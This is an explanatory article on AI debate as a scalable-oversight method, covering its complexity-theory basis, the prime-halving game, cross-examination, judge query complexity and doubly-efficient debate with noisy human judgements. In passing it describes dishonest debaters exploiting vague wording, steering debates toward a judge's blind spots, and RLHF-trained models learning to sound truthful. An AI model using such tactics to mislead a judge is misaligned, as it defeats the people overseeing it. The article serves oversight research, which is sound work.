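# Which tasks should AI debate help with? Predictions from complexity theory and the experimental record

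## What is AI debate, and why describe it with complexity classes?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. The judge is a person or, in many experiments, a smaller AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict is the reward, so if the method works, a system that learns to win debates should learn to give answers that withstand an opponent's criticism. Researchers classify debate as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways to keep human feedback accurate when the supervised system knows more or reasons better than the human.

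In machine learning, "debate" also refers to methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods from debate with a judge, which is the only one of the two proposed for oversight.

### The game

The rules are short:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
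4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

The 2018 rules let both debaters give the same answer at step 2, so neither has to lie. The judge needs to be told what counts as winning, and Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding the debater who "said the most useful true thing". After training, users can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

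Their example is a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would choose it. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The full case for the right answer is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows only one branch of it. The hope is that when both debaters are strong and each attacks the other's weakest point, that branch is good evidence about the whole tree.

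This only works if the judge is strict in ways that people might find odd. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she has admitted that her first answer was not the best one, and she loses. A debater also loses if one of her points is refuted, however good the others were. Irving and colleagues concede that human judges may need explicit instruction on this, because a person who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one is tempted to keep believing the moving one.

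*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a more practical example. One debater writes a large change to some software and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library, and disputes what the library does. The writer cites the documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge now has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the rest of the code.

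Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They write that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium (where neither debater can do better by changing strategy alone), and that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium. The claim could be true and training could still fail to reach the honest strategy. The claim itself can fail if the judge already believes the lie, because a sound refutation may not shift that belief. Irving and colleagues list this among their reasons to worry.

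### What experimenters compare it with

Experimenters usually change one rule by assigning the debaters opposite answers, one correct and one incorrect. If the debaters could choose, both might tell the truth, and the experimenters would not learn whether a debater can win by lying.

Experiments usually measure judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the answer that the dataset marks as correct. With two answers to choose from, blind guessing scores 50%. Because this measure requires questions with known answers, experimenters have to create the gap between judge and debaters, typically by hiding a source text from the judge or using a weaker model as judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that the theoretical guarantees concern debaters that have finished training against the judge, whereas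 their experiments, like much of the earlier work, prompt existing models to debate.

A judge's accuracy after reading debates needs a baseline for comparison. If a judge picks the right answer 80% of the time with debates and would have scored 80% unaided, the debates did not improve its accuracy. The first baseline is therefore direct judging, in which the judge sees the question and the candidate answers and chooses without any AI adviser. This controls for what the judge already knew. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) consider that control essential, since a human judge may happen to know the answer and an AI judge may have seen the question in its training data. In their own experiments, they control for prior knowledge by asking each judge for an answer before the debate and again after it. Where the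 task involves a hidden text, Kenton and colleagues run direct judging twice, once without the text and once with it. The run with the text shows how well the judge could do with all the evidence.

The second baseline is consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues to the judge, answers the judge's questions, and may be assigned the wrong answer to defend. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't distinguish true outputs from plausible ones, this method trains the model to sound truthful. To imitate this, Michael and colleagues gave their consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They also doubled the consultant's length limits, so that the judge saw as much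 argument and quotation per round as in a debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) makes the proportion exactly half by running each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once the incorrect one.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, though, because the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time, which makes it worse than most advisers people would actually consult. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own comparison, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also notes that the baseline can become artificially weak when the consultant has to argue for something it would not endorse. Kenton and colleagues therefore add an "open" version in which the consultant picks its side. A win over ordinary consultancy shows that an opponent protects the judge from a bad adviser, but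 the judge might do just as well with no adviser at all, so the comparison with direct judging is the harder test.

### Sums, sudokus and board games

Accuracy figures show where debate helped among the questions tested. Predicting where else it might help requires an explanation of what makes a task suitable for debate, and computational complexity theory offers one. This branch of mathematics classifies problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows as the problems get larger.

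Adding two n-digit numbers column by column takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n. Multiplying them by the grade-school method takes about n² steps (Aaronson, 2011, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*). Both methods run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A method that tries every string of n zeros and ones must try 2ⁿ strings. For n = 100, the addition takes about a hundred steps, the multiplication about ten thousand, and the exhaustive search about 10³⁰. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as whether two given numbers add up to a third.

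Theorists use polynomial time as their stand-in for "feasible", a convention that goes back to two 1965 papers by Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (Ladha, Luo and Tian, 2026) defends it. Part of its appeal is that the choice of computer model hardly matters, as long as the model is reasonable, and that a fast program that calls another fast program is still fast. But it only roughly matches ordinary usage, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and useless. Aaronson's answer rests on experience rather than proof. Polynomial time and practical efficiency have coincided so often that theorists grew comfortable equating them. Ladha and colleagues still grant that what counts as feasible varies with context, and that in some specialties even reading the whole input is too much, as it often is for a human judge with a long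 document.

Sudoku illustrates NP. Filling in a hard grid may take a long search, but checking a completed one only requires looking for repeats in the rows, columns and boxes. (The ordinary 9×9 puzzle has a fixed size, so the theory concerns sudokus on grids of any size.) NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof, called a certificate or witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. For the question "does this puzzle have a solution?", the completed grid is a certificate. The definition requires nothing of the "no" answers, so if a puzzle has no solution, there may be no short proof of that. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve the problem in polynomial time needs no certificate. Nearly all complexity theorists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

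One example of a PSPACE problem is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game that must end within a limited number of moves. A record of one game that the first player won would not settle the question, because the second player may have blundered. The first player must have a move such that, whatever the reply, they have another good move, and so on until they win. A computer can settle this by playing out every possible game. If each player always has ten legal moves and the game lasts twenty moves, there are 10²⁰ games to play out, but the computer needs to remember only the current game and a little bookkeeping for each move in it. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation takes. Demaine and Hearn report in *Playing Games with Algorithms* that many two-player games of bounded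 length are PSPACE-complete, meaning that they are as hard as any problem in the class. Without a bound on length, solving games like chess and Go on boards of any size provably takes exponential time. PSPACE contains all of NP, and again theorists believe but cannot prove that it is larger.

Irving and colleagues matched these classes to increasingly powerful forms of supervision. P corresponds to tasks a person can do, which an AI system can learn by imitation. NP corresponds to tasks a person cannot do but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. Debate corresponds to the board game, because the first debater needs an answer for which every objection has a reply, every objection to that reply has a further reply, and so on. The resemblance is exact enough to give a theorem that a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally.

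### Why the judge becomes a computation

The judge in that theorem is not a person. Irving and colleagues replace the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, H, which takes in a statement and returns one bit, true or false. They do this because a theorem needs a judge with a definition, and nobody has one for human judgement. The substitution keeps one feature of the human judge, a limit on how much work it can do, and throws out the rest, including prejudice, fatigue and a weakness for confident speakers. (The later theory papers call the debaters "provers" and the judge the "verifier", terms from the older study of interactive proofs.)

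For many real tasks, a fixed algorithm is a poor substitute for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a law or a contract. Whether a clause is right depends on how people interpret it, a misplaced comma can cost millions, and no existing program spells out the standard in its code. The paper therefore models human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step without showing how it reached the answer. An oracle can also represent outside facts, such as a web search result or a sensor reading.

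When the judge queries the oracle, a real person has to answer, whereas a debater's query only requires the AI system to predict, from what it has learned about people, how a person would answer. The number of queries the judge makes therefore measures how much human work the debate requires, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues want that number to stay fixed however long the contract gets. This limit is much stricter than polynomial time, and more realistic, because the aim is to avoid paying experts to read every contract in full.

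How much of this applies to actual AI systems is open to dispute. Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) go further in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They argue that no physical computer, however intelligent, is likely to solve the hardest instances of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP). When an AI system seems to do so, as the protein-folding program AlphaFold does, they argue that it has probably learned something about the instances that occur in nature. If so, AI's advantage over people may come less from computation than from knowing things that people haven't learned. Lechner and colleagues add that even if the honest side has a winning strategy, training may not find it.

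Both objections are fair, and they are strong reasons not to read the theorems as a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. They are weaker reasons to reject a more modest use of the classes, which is to sort questions by what a limited judge would need to check an answer: nothing, a certificate, or a long exchange in which every claim meets its best reply. For a real task, we can ask whether a short piece of evidence would settle it, whether it splits into parts that a judge could check one at a time, and how much work the checking would take. No theorem shows that reading comprehension or a physics exam has such properties, or that a human judge is enough like H for them to matter. Those are inferences and could be wrong, but they yield predictions, and there are now enough experiments to test whether the tasks on which debate helps have these properties.

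## How can a limited judge decide problems it could not solve?

A beginner at Go can't tell which side is winning from a half-finished board, but she can if two perfect players finish the game in front of her, because she only has to check that they follow the rules and count the score. Irving and colleagues generalize this by proving that, for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that the debater with the right answer wins if both debaters play as well as possible. The judge depends on the problem, just as a Go referee needs the rules of Go.

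### From no debaters to many turns

H is the judge, q is the question, and H(q, x) is the judge's verdict after reading q and a statement x. Alice wants the verdict "yes" and Bob wants "no".

With no debaters, the judge computes H(q) alone and can answer the questions in P. If Alice may make one statement x, the right answer is "yes" whenever some x convinces the judge, written ∃x H(q, x). The questions that can be decided this way make up NP, and x is the certificate, such as the completed sudoku grid.

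If Bob can reply, Alice wins only if she has a statement x such that the judge still says yes for every reply y (written ∀y). The vacation question has this form, provided that the judge can compare any two destinations. Alice names one, Bob names a better one if it exists, and the judge makes a single comparison. Alice can be sure of winning only if she names the best destination, so the judge learns which one is best without surveying them all. Theorists call this class of questions Σ₂P, the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy". Each further turn adds a quantifier (∃ or ∀) and moves the debate up a level.

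| Statements in the debate | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
|---|---|---|
| none | H(q) | P |
| 1 | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| 2 | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P, second level |
| n, a fixed number | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | ΣₙP, nth level |
| a number that grows polynomially with the length of q | the same, with as many turns as q requires | PSPACE |

The number of turns in the last row depends on the question, as a game on a larger board takes more moves. One debater is also enough for PSPACE if the judge may ask random questions, but that theorem is much less obvious. The abstract of the 2018 paper contrasts PSPACE for debate with NP for "direct judging", apparently because the term there covers a judge who checks an answer that an AI system has supplied. A judge with no AI help can decide only problems in P.

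The gain from extra turns depends on the unproven belief that these classes differ. If P equaled PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge could solve every one of these problems alone and the debaters would add nothing. A proof that rules this out looks far off. Nobody has proved that quantum computers can efficiently solve a problem that ordinary ones can't, and *Doing my oracle duty*, a post on Aaronson's blog, points out that such a proof would also show that P and PSPACE differ.

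### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues' best example is counting the primes up to 2ⁿ. A computer can quickly check whether one number is prime, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check, and the fastest counting method they cite takes about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. A debate settles the count in n rounds, so for n = 100 it takes 100 rounds, while the counting method takes about 10¹⁵ steps.

Suppose n = 6. There are 18 primes up to 64, and 11 of them are no larger than 32. Alice claims that there are 19. The judge asks her to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and checks that the two parts add up to 19. If they do, at least one must be wrong, because the true total is 18. Bob points to a wrong part, and Alice must then split it.

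| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 + 8 | 11 + 7 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 + 4 | 4 + 3 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 + 0 | 0 + 0 | 51 |

After six halvings, Alice is left claiming that 51 is prime. The judge tests 51, finds that it is 3 × 17, and rules for Bob. The judge does six additions and one primality test in the whole debate.

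Alice could have placed her extra prime elsewhere, but she could not have got rid of it. If she had said 18 at the start and split it honestly each time, Bob would have had no false half to choose, and any dispute would have ended at a single number about which Alice was right. So her best strategy is to tell the truth, even though the judge never knows how many primes there are.

The same zooming in works for other totals. Irving and colleagues note that even a plain average over a large dataset requires a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. The debaters also need a way of naming subsets that the judge can understand. Numbers come in order, so "33 to 64" clearly names a subset, but many real collections of evidence have no obvious order.

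### Why memory is the limit

Irving and colleagues prove the theorem formally in just two sentences by citing a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of alternating ∃ and ∀ quantifiers with a quick check at the end. This chain is already a debate in which Alice chooses at each ∃ and Bob chooses at each ∀.

Halving also shows roughly why the textbook result is true. If a program's entire state at any moment fits into 100 bits, it can pass through at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, before it repeats one and loops forever. Alice claims that such a program ends by printing "yes", and she writes down the 100 bits that she says describe its state halfway through the run. If her final answer is wrong, then either the program doesn't get from the start to her midpoint or it doesn't get from her midpoint to her ending. Bob says which, and Alice writes down the midpoint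 of that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge carries out that step to see who is right.

Each round cuts the run in half, so the run can be exponentially long. But the judge has to read the states that Alice writes down, so the program can use only a polynomial amount of memory. Debate can't decide problems outside PSPACE, because a computer could settle any such debate as it would a board game of limited length, by playing out every transcript and remembering only the current one.

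Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the judge can see only a few consecutive statements at a time. In the prime game, for instance, the judge needs only the latest range and count. Irving and colleagues suspect, however, that people would make more mistakes if they judged this way.

The halving argument needs a program that always does the same thing from the same state. In a simulation with random noise, Alice could choose the noise so that each step looked plausible but the overall outcome was wildly improbable, and Bob would have no false step to point to. Irving and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question. However, they doubt that practical AI systems could learn to play that version, and they leave finding a more natural one as an open problem.

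### Questioning copies of a debater

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020), in *Writeup*, describe debates that a team at OpenAI held in 2019 between two people, one of whom defended a wrong answer to a physics puzzle. Under the rules the team settled on, each argument had to fit into 250 characters, which is too short to be precise about an unfamiliar concept. Dishonest debaters exploited this by waiting to see which part of their argument was attacked before deciding what they had meant.

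They show the trick with primes. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but Alice claims there are five. She splits the five into three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3 and 5. If he disputes the second, she lists 5 and 7. She can defend either count, but the total is wrong because it includes 5 twice.

Bob can ask Alice to clarify one ambiguous word, but this stops working when too much needs clarifying. If the memory of the earlier program were far too large to write out in the debate, Alice could only describe the midpoint vaguely. Exponentially many exact states may fit her description. The program could reach some of them from the start, and others lead to her ending, but none does both. Bob can't say which half is false, because that depends on which state Alice will later say she meant.

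Cross-examination addresses this problem. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which has seen nothing said since, and quote its answer to the judge. In the prime example, he asks a copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it says yes, Alice's two ranges overlap and her addition is wrong. If it says no, the second range contains only one prime. The judge needs to read only the exchange that Bob chooses to quote.

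In theory this raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP, which resembles NP except that the certificate may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time. Imagine a sudoku with 2¹⁰⁰ rows and 2¹⁰⁰ columns, whose clues follow from some short rule. Alice claims that it has a solution, which is too long to write out. Bob picks two cells in the same row and asks one copy of Alice what is in the first and another copy what is in the second. If Alice knew both cells, she could just name two different numbers, but each copy is told about only one, so its answer can depend only on that cell. The answers that the copies would give for all the cells therefore form one fixed grid. If the puzzle has no solution, that grid must contain a repeat or contradict a clue somewhere, and Bob can ask about the cells where it does. (If the copies answer at random, he can ask several of them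 about the same cell and quote the contradiction.)

NEXP is provably larger than NP, so the advantage over checking a short certificate doesn't rest on an unproven belief. For PSPACE, it rests on the belief that PSPACE is larger than NP.

The argument needs Bob to know what Alice's copies would answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he does, because the two debaters are copies of the same system and each knows whatever the other knows. But a dishonest debater now wants its copies to agree with one another while remaining unpredictable to its opponent, which is yet another copy. They think such a game has no equilibrium, in which case "best play" may have no clear meaning. People can't be copied, so the team relied on its human debaters' good faith. If an answer surprised the questioner, the debaters went back to the earlier round, fixed the answer, and replayed the debate from there. Barnes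 and colleagues had the impression, though not a measurement, that cross-examination helped with the physics puzzles too.

### How much does the judge have to read?

A polynomial-time judge may still have a lot to read, such as a transcript of a million words. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits that the judge must look at, in the question and the transcript together, to be certain of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

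Their main tool is a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. An AND gate, for example, gives 1 if both of its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. Any fixed computation on inputs of a given length can be laid out as a circuit. The debate then goes as follows:

1. Alice, who claims that the circuit's final output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
2. Bob writes the number of one gate whose value, he says, doesn't follow from its two inputs. If Alice has written 1 for the final gate, he can simply point to that.
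3. The judge reads the gate number, looks up the value that Alice gave for that gate and for its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If Alice is wrong about the output, she must be wrong about at least one gate, because a circuit whose gates are all correct gives the correct output. The judge reads log₂(size) bits to learn which gate Bob is pointing to, plus three bits to check it. For a circuit of 2²⁰ gates (about a million), the total is 23 bits.

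Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination too, although Bob doesn't question anyone. Both forms rely on commitment. Here, Alice fills in the whole circuit before she knows where Bob will look, so she can't adjust her values to suit his choice.

They compare it with an older kind of game in which the debaters walk down through the circuit from the final gate, taking turns to choose which input to follow, until they reach a bit of the question that the judge can look up. The judge reads one bit per layer of gates and one more at the end. For a circuit with a thousand layers of a thousand gates, the judge would read 1,001 bits in the older game and 23 in the newer one. But the newer game requires Alice to write out a million gate values, nearly all of which the judge never reads. Debate query complexity doesn't count this writing or the debaters' thinking.

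The same trick works on the judge's own computation. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, however much that judge reads, Alice can end by writing out the judge's computation gate by gate, and Bob then points to a mistake in it. A new judge checks only that gate. A polynomial-time judge corresponds to a circuit of polynomial size, and the logarithm of a polynomial is at most a constant times log n, where n is the length of the question. The new judge therefore needs to read only on the order of log n bits to decide any PSPACE problem.

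The converse also holds, so the problems that debate can decide when the judge reads on the order of log n bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The "/poly" means that the computer also receives advice of polynomial length, which must be the same for all questions of a given length. The definition allows advice because a circuit handles only one length of input, so each length can have its own design. To prove the converse, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the locations a judge could read. A judge who reads at most k bits, and uses the earlier bits to choose where to look next, can reach at most 2ᵏ locations over all possible debates. If k is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial in n. The debaters can therefore leave out the rounds that the judge would never look at, and the advice can be a polynomial-size table of the judge's instructions.

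Counting locations also shows that the judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the answer can depend on every one of the question's n bits, as it does when the question is whether a string contains an odd number of ones. If the judge read fewer, there would be a bit of the question that it never read in any debate, and changing that bit could change the right answer without changing the verdict. For a question of a million bits, the minimum is 20. If the judge may toss coins and be wrong up to a third of the time, the minimum falls by at most three bits.

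The number of bits the judge needs may not be much higher than this either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that proving the judge needs even log₂ n + 6 bits for some NP problem would also prove that every circuit for that problem has at least 8n gates. The best such circuit bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5n, and researchers have found these bounds very hard to improve.

The paper's conclusion slightly overstates its result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a million-bit input requires "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is, but 20 is the minimum, and "on the order of log n" allows any constant multiple of it. For an input of that size, the method takes 43 bits if the circuit to be checked has n² gates and 63 if it has n³, which is still very little to read. A larger limitation is that the judge must know how the gates are wired, and nobody has a circuit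 diagram for deciding whether a contract is fair. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as open whether so little reading is enough when the judge is an opaque neural network, when the verdict depends on human values, or when the debaters have limited computing power. They also don't know whether the amount of reading would grow anything like logarithmically in debates between actual language models.

### An unerring judge and perfect debaters

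The judge in all these results has limited time but never makes a mistake. In the prime game, the debate ends on a single number, and Alice can choose which. She can put her extra prime into either half of the range, provided that half contains a number that isn't prime, so she can steer the debate to any non-prime in the range, such as 51 or 57. If the judge wrongly believes that even one of these is prime, Alice can win with a false count. A judge who is right about 99% of numbers can still be beaten, because a dishonest debater will look for the other 1%. This follows from the rules of the game, but the theorem has no bearing on how often AI debaters would find such errors in a human judge. Irving and colleagues write that there should be some threshold of judging ability beyond which only the debaters' own capacity limits debate, and that the question is whether people are above it.

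"Polynomial time" is also an odd way to describe a human judge. A commenter on Hubinger (2020), *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, says that he can solve any logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is as hard as anything in NP, but that he can't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. Complexity classes describe how work grows as problems get larger, whereas a human judge has a roughly fixed amount of attention. The length of a debate's last step is therefore likely to matter more to a human judge than its complexity class.

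The assumption of best play is harder to do without. Hubinger explains that a method reaches a complexity class if a person who knew that the AI system was playing optimally would be right to trust its answers to every problem in that class. That person may still be unable to check the answers or tell whether the system was playing optimally. Another commenter objects that if no machine we could build solves problems outside P, then no machine can play these games perfectly, so an argument about perfect players doesn't establish that the systems we actually train are safe. The reply in the same thread is that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if they have a proof that it would converge given unlimited data and computing power. Both points seem right. The theorem provides very little assurance that a real system is safe,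 but a method under which lying was a winning strategy even for perfect players would be a poor one to start from. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who play nearly optimally will be nearly honest, but they admit that this hope is "far from a solid argument".

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the theorem only as an analogy, to suggest that the supervisor's limits need not be the limits of the system. In principle, the system could go as far as its own capacity and training allowed. The paper leaves the question of how far real systems get to experiments, beginning with a toy game on images of handwritten digits.

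The least realistic assumption is that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues object that the original framework needs an honest debater who can simulate exponentially many steps of computation. The prime game needs one too. With n = 100, Bob has to guess which half is false in the first round unless he can count the primes among roughly 10³⁰ numbers.

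## What can debate guarantee when the honest debater has limited computing power?

The honest player in the prime game needs so much computing power because the question is so hard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict their doubly-efficient debate to questions that a computer could answer in polynomial time if it could ask people for judgements along the way. As far as anyone knows, counting the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ is not one of them. For the questions that qualify, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than it would take to find the answer alone, and the judge needs far less. The debate saves human work, because the judge may need only one human judgement to settle a question that depends on thousands.

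The running example is a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She gives an AI system a plan to search the literature, throw out studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomized trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks, combine the results statistically, and measure how much the studies differ and work out why. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a "clear flaw" requires judgement, so that step is a query to the oracle. Suppose the search finds 1,000 studies. The system can predict what an expert would say about each, but the researcher has no particular reason to trust the predictions, and checking them all would take 1,000 expert readings.

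### The definition

Three quantities describe a protocol: the time the honest debater needs, the time the judge needs, and the number of oracle queries the judge makes. Alice argues that the plan's answer is "yes" and Bob that it is "no". The protocol has to meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the right answer is "yes" and Alice is honest, the judge rules for her with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
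- Soundness: if the right answer is "no" and Bob is honest, the judge rules for Alice with probability at most s, whatever she does.

Here c must be above 1/2 and s below it. "Whatever Bob does" includes using unlimited computing power, while the honest debater must run in polynomial time. This formalizes the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A doubly-efficient protocol must also keep the judge's time at most proportional to the length of the question and of a single query. The number of queries must grow more slowly than the question's length, and ideally stay constant.

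*How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on verification with a single AI system, objects that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. The definition allows the liar any advantage in computing power, so the two systems don't have to be equal in that respect. But it does require an honest debater, and it guarantees nothing if both debaters depart from the honest strategy.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that self-play training will find the honest strategy, because that strategy is feasible and wins more often. After training, the debate still runs, but people no longer answer the judge's queries. Users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects, so Bob has to remain a good critic.

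### Finding one faulty step

Suppose first that everybody would give the same answer to any question of judgement. If the plan takes T steps and a limited amount of memory, S, the debaters can use the halving game, and both now have enough computing power to play it. Alice runs the plan once and keeps a record. Bob reruns whatever is in dispute, which takes him fewer than 2T steps in total. The judge reads about log₂ T snapshots of the program's memory and needs at most one human judgement.

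For the caffeine review, each snapshot has to contain everything the rest of the plan needs, such as the studies kept so far and their results. With 1,000 steps, the judge would have to read about ten such lists. Cross-examination spares the judge this:

1. Alice writes out the whole transcript of the plan, including a predicted expert answer for each study.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, and the earlier entries on which it depends.
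3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, asking a person if it is a matter of judgement. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if not, Bob does.

As in the gate-checking game, a wrong answer requires at least one faulty step, so unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest Alice. Bob finds the faulty step by running the plan himself and looking for the first place where his results differ from hers. Unlike in that game, some of the "gates" are human judgements, and the debaters' own work counts. The honest debater always wins, and one expert reading replaces 1,000, or would replace a million if the task needed that many.

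### When people disagree

Experts often disagree about whether a study's flaws are serious. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model this by treating each query as if the judge picked a person at random and asked them. Each query then has some probability of a "yes", and the plan becomes a random computation. Alice claims that it ends in "yes" with probability at least 2/3. If she is wrong, the theorem takes the probability to be below 1/3. At each step, the debate goes as follows:

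1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the transcript is a "yes".
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. Each number comes from a copy of the debater that cannot see the other's.
3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, they record "yes", and otherwise "no".
4. Bob may stop the debate and claim that Alice's probability was wrong. The judge then puts that question to many people. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to Alice's figure, she wins, and otherwise Bob does.

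If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry decides it.

Suppose Alice says that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The random numbers are 0.62 and 0.91, which add up to 1.53. Dropping the whole part leaves 0.53, which is below 0.75, so they record a flaw and leave the study out.

The joint draw stops Alice from choosing the outcomes herself. Suppose 20 studies are unfavourable to her side and each has a three-quarters chance of exclusion. If she chose the outcomes, she could exclude all 20, and each exclusion would look reasonable. A fair draw would exclude all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. One honest debater is enough to keep the draw fair, because adding a uniformly random number to any other number and dropping the whole part gives a uniformly random result. This solves the problem Irving and colleagues had with noisy simulations, where a dishonest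 debater could pick the noise.

With noisy judgements, the honest debater is no longer certain to win. The theorem gives c = 3/5 and s = 2/5, so the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict is enough to raise this to 99%.

### How much may small errors matter?

People's answers only give the judge an estimate of each probability, so Alice can make small errors without being caught. If she errs in the same direction at every step, the errors could add up and change the final answer. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz, which means that changing every oracle probability by at most ε changes the probability of a final "yes" by less than K × ε. When K is small, small errors have little effect on the outcome. Any plan with T steps meets the condition with K roughly equal to T, but a K that large is useless.

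Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a survey. A few errors hardly change the average of many yes-or-no answers, but a single error changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. They remark that it is "almost not meaningful" to ask for the second kind of statistic when each answer is uncertain.

The same procedure can have a small K on one question and a large K on another. Suppose a procedure collects 1,001 independent judgements and goes with the majority. If 70% of people would say "yes" to each, K is at most 5, however many judgements are collected. If only 50.7% would, the majority is still "yes" about two times in three, but K is about 25 because slightly different opinions would have produced the other answer.

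K determines how many human judgements the debate needs, because the judge has to detect errors of about 1/K, and estimating a proportion to within 1/K takes on the order of K² judgements. Carrying out the plan with human raters, without a debate, takes at most T judgements. The debate can therefore save human work only if K² is well below T. For the close vote, K² is about 600 and T is 1,001, so even a small constant factor on K² would eliminate the saving.

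The three protocols require the following resources, ignoring constant factors. Here l is the length of one query, such as the text of one study.

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | 1 |
| Whole transcript | T log T | l log T | 1 |
| Whole transcript, noisy judgements | K² T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

### A constant of twenty million

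If K stays fixed as the plan gets longer, so does the number of human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the most interesting case, but the number is very large. When Bob stops the debate over a question of judgement, the judge collects 192 d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up to a whole number. For K = 1, this is about 20 million. The 2023 preprint and the 2024 ICML version give the same formula.

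The number is so large because the test is strict. For Alice to win with K = 1, the share of raters who say "yes" must fall within 1/600 of her figure. If she said 75%, she wins if the share is between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

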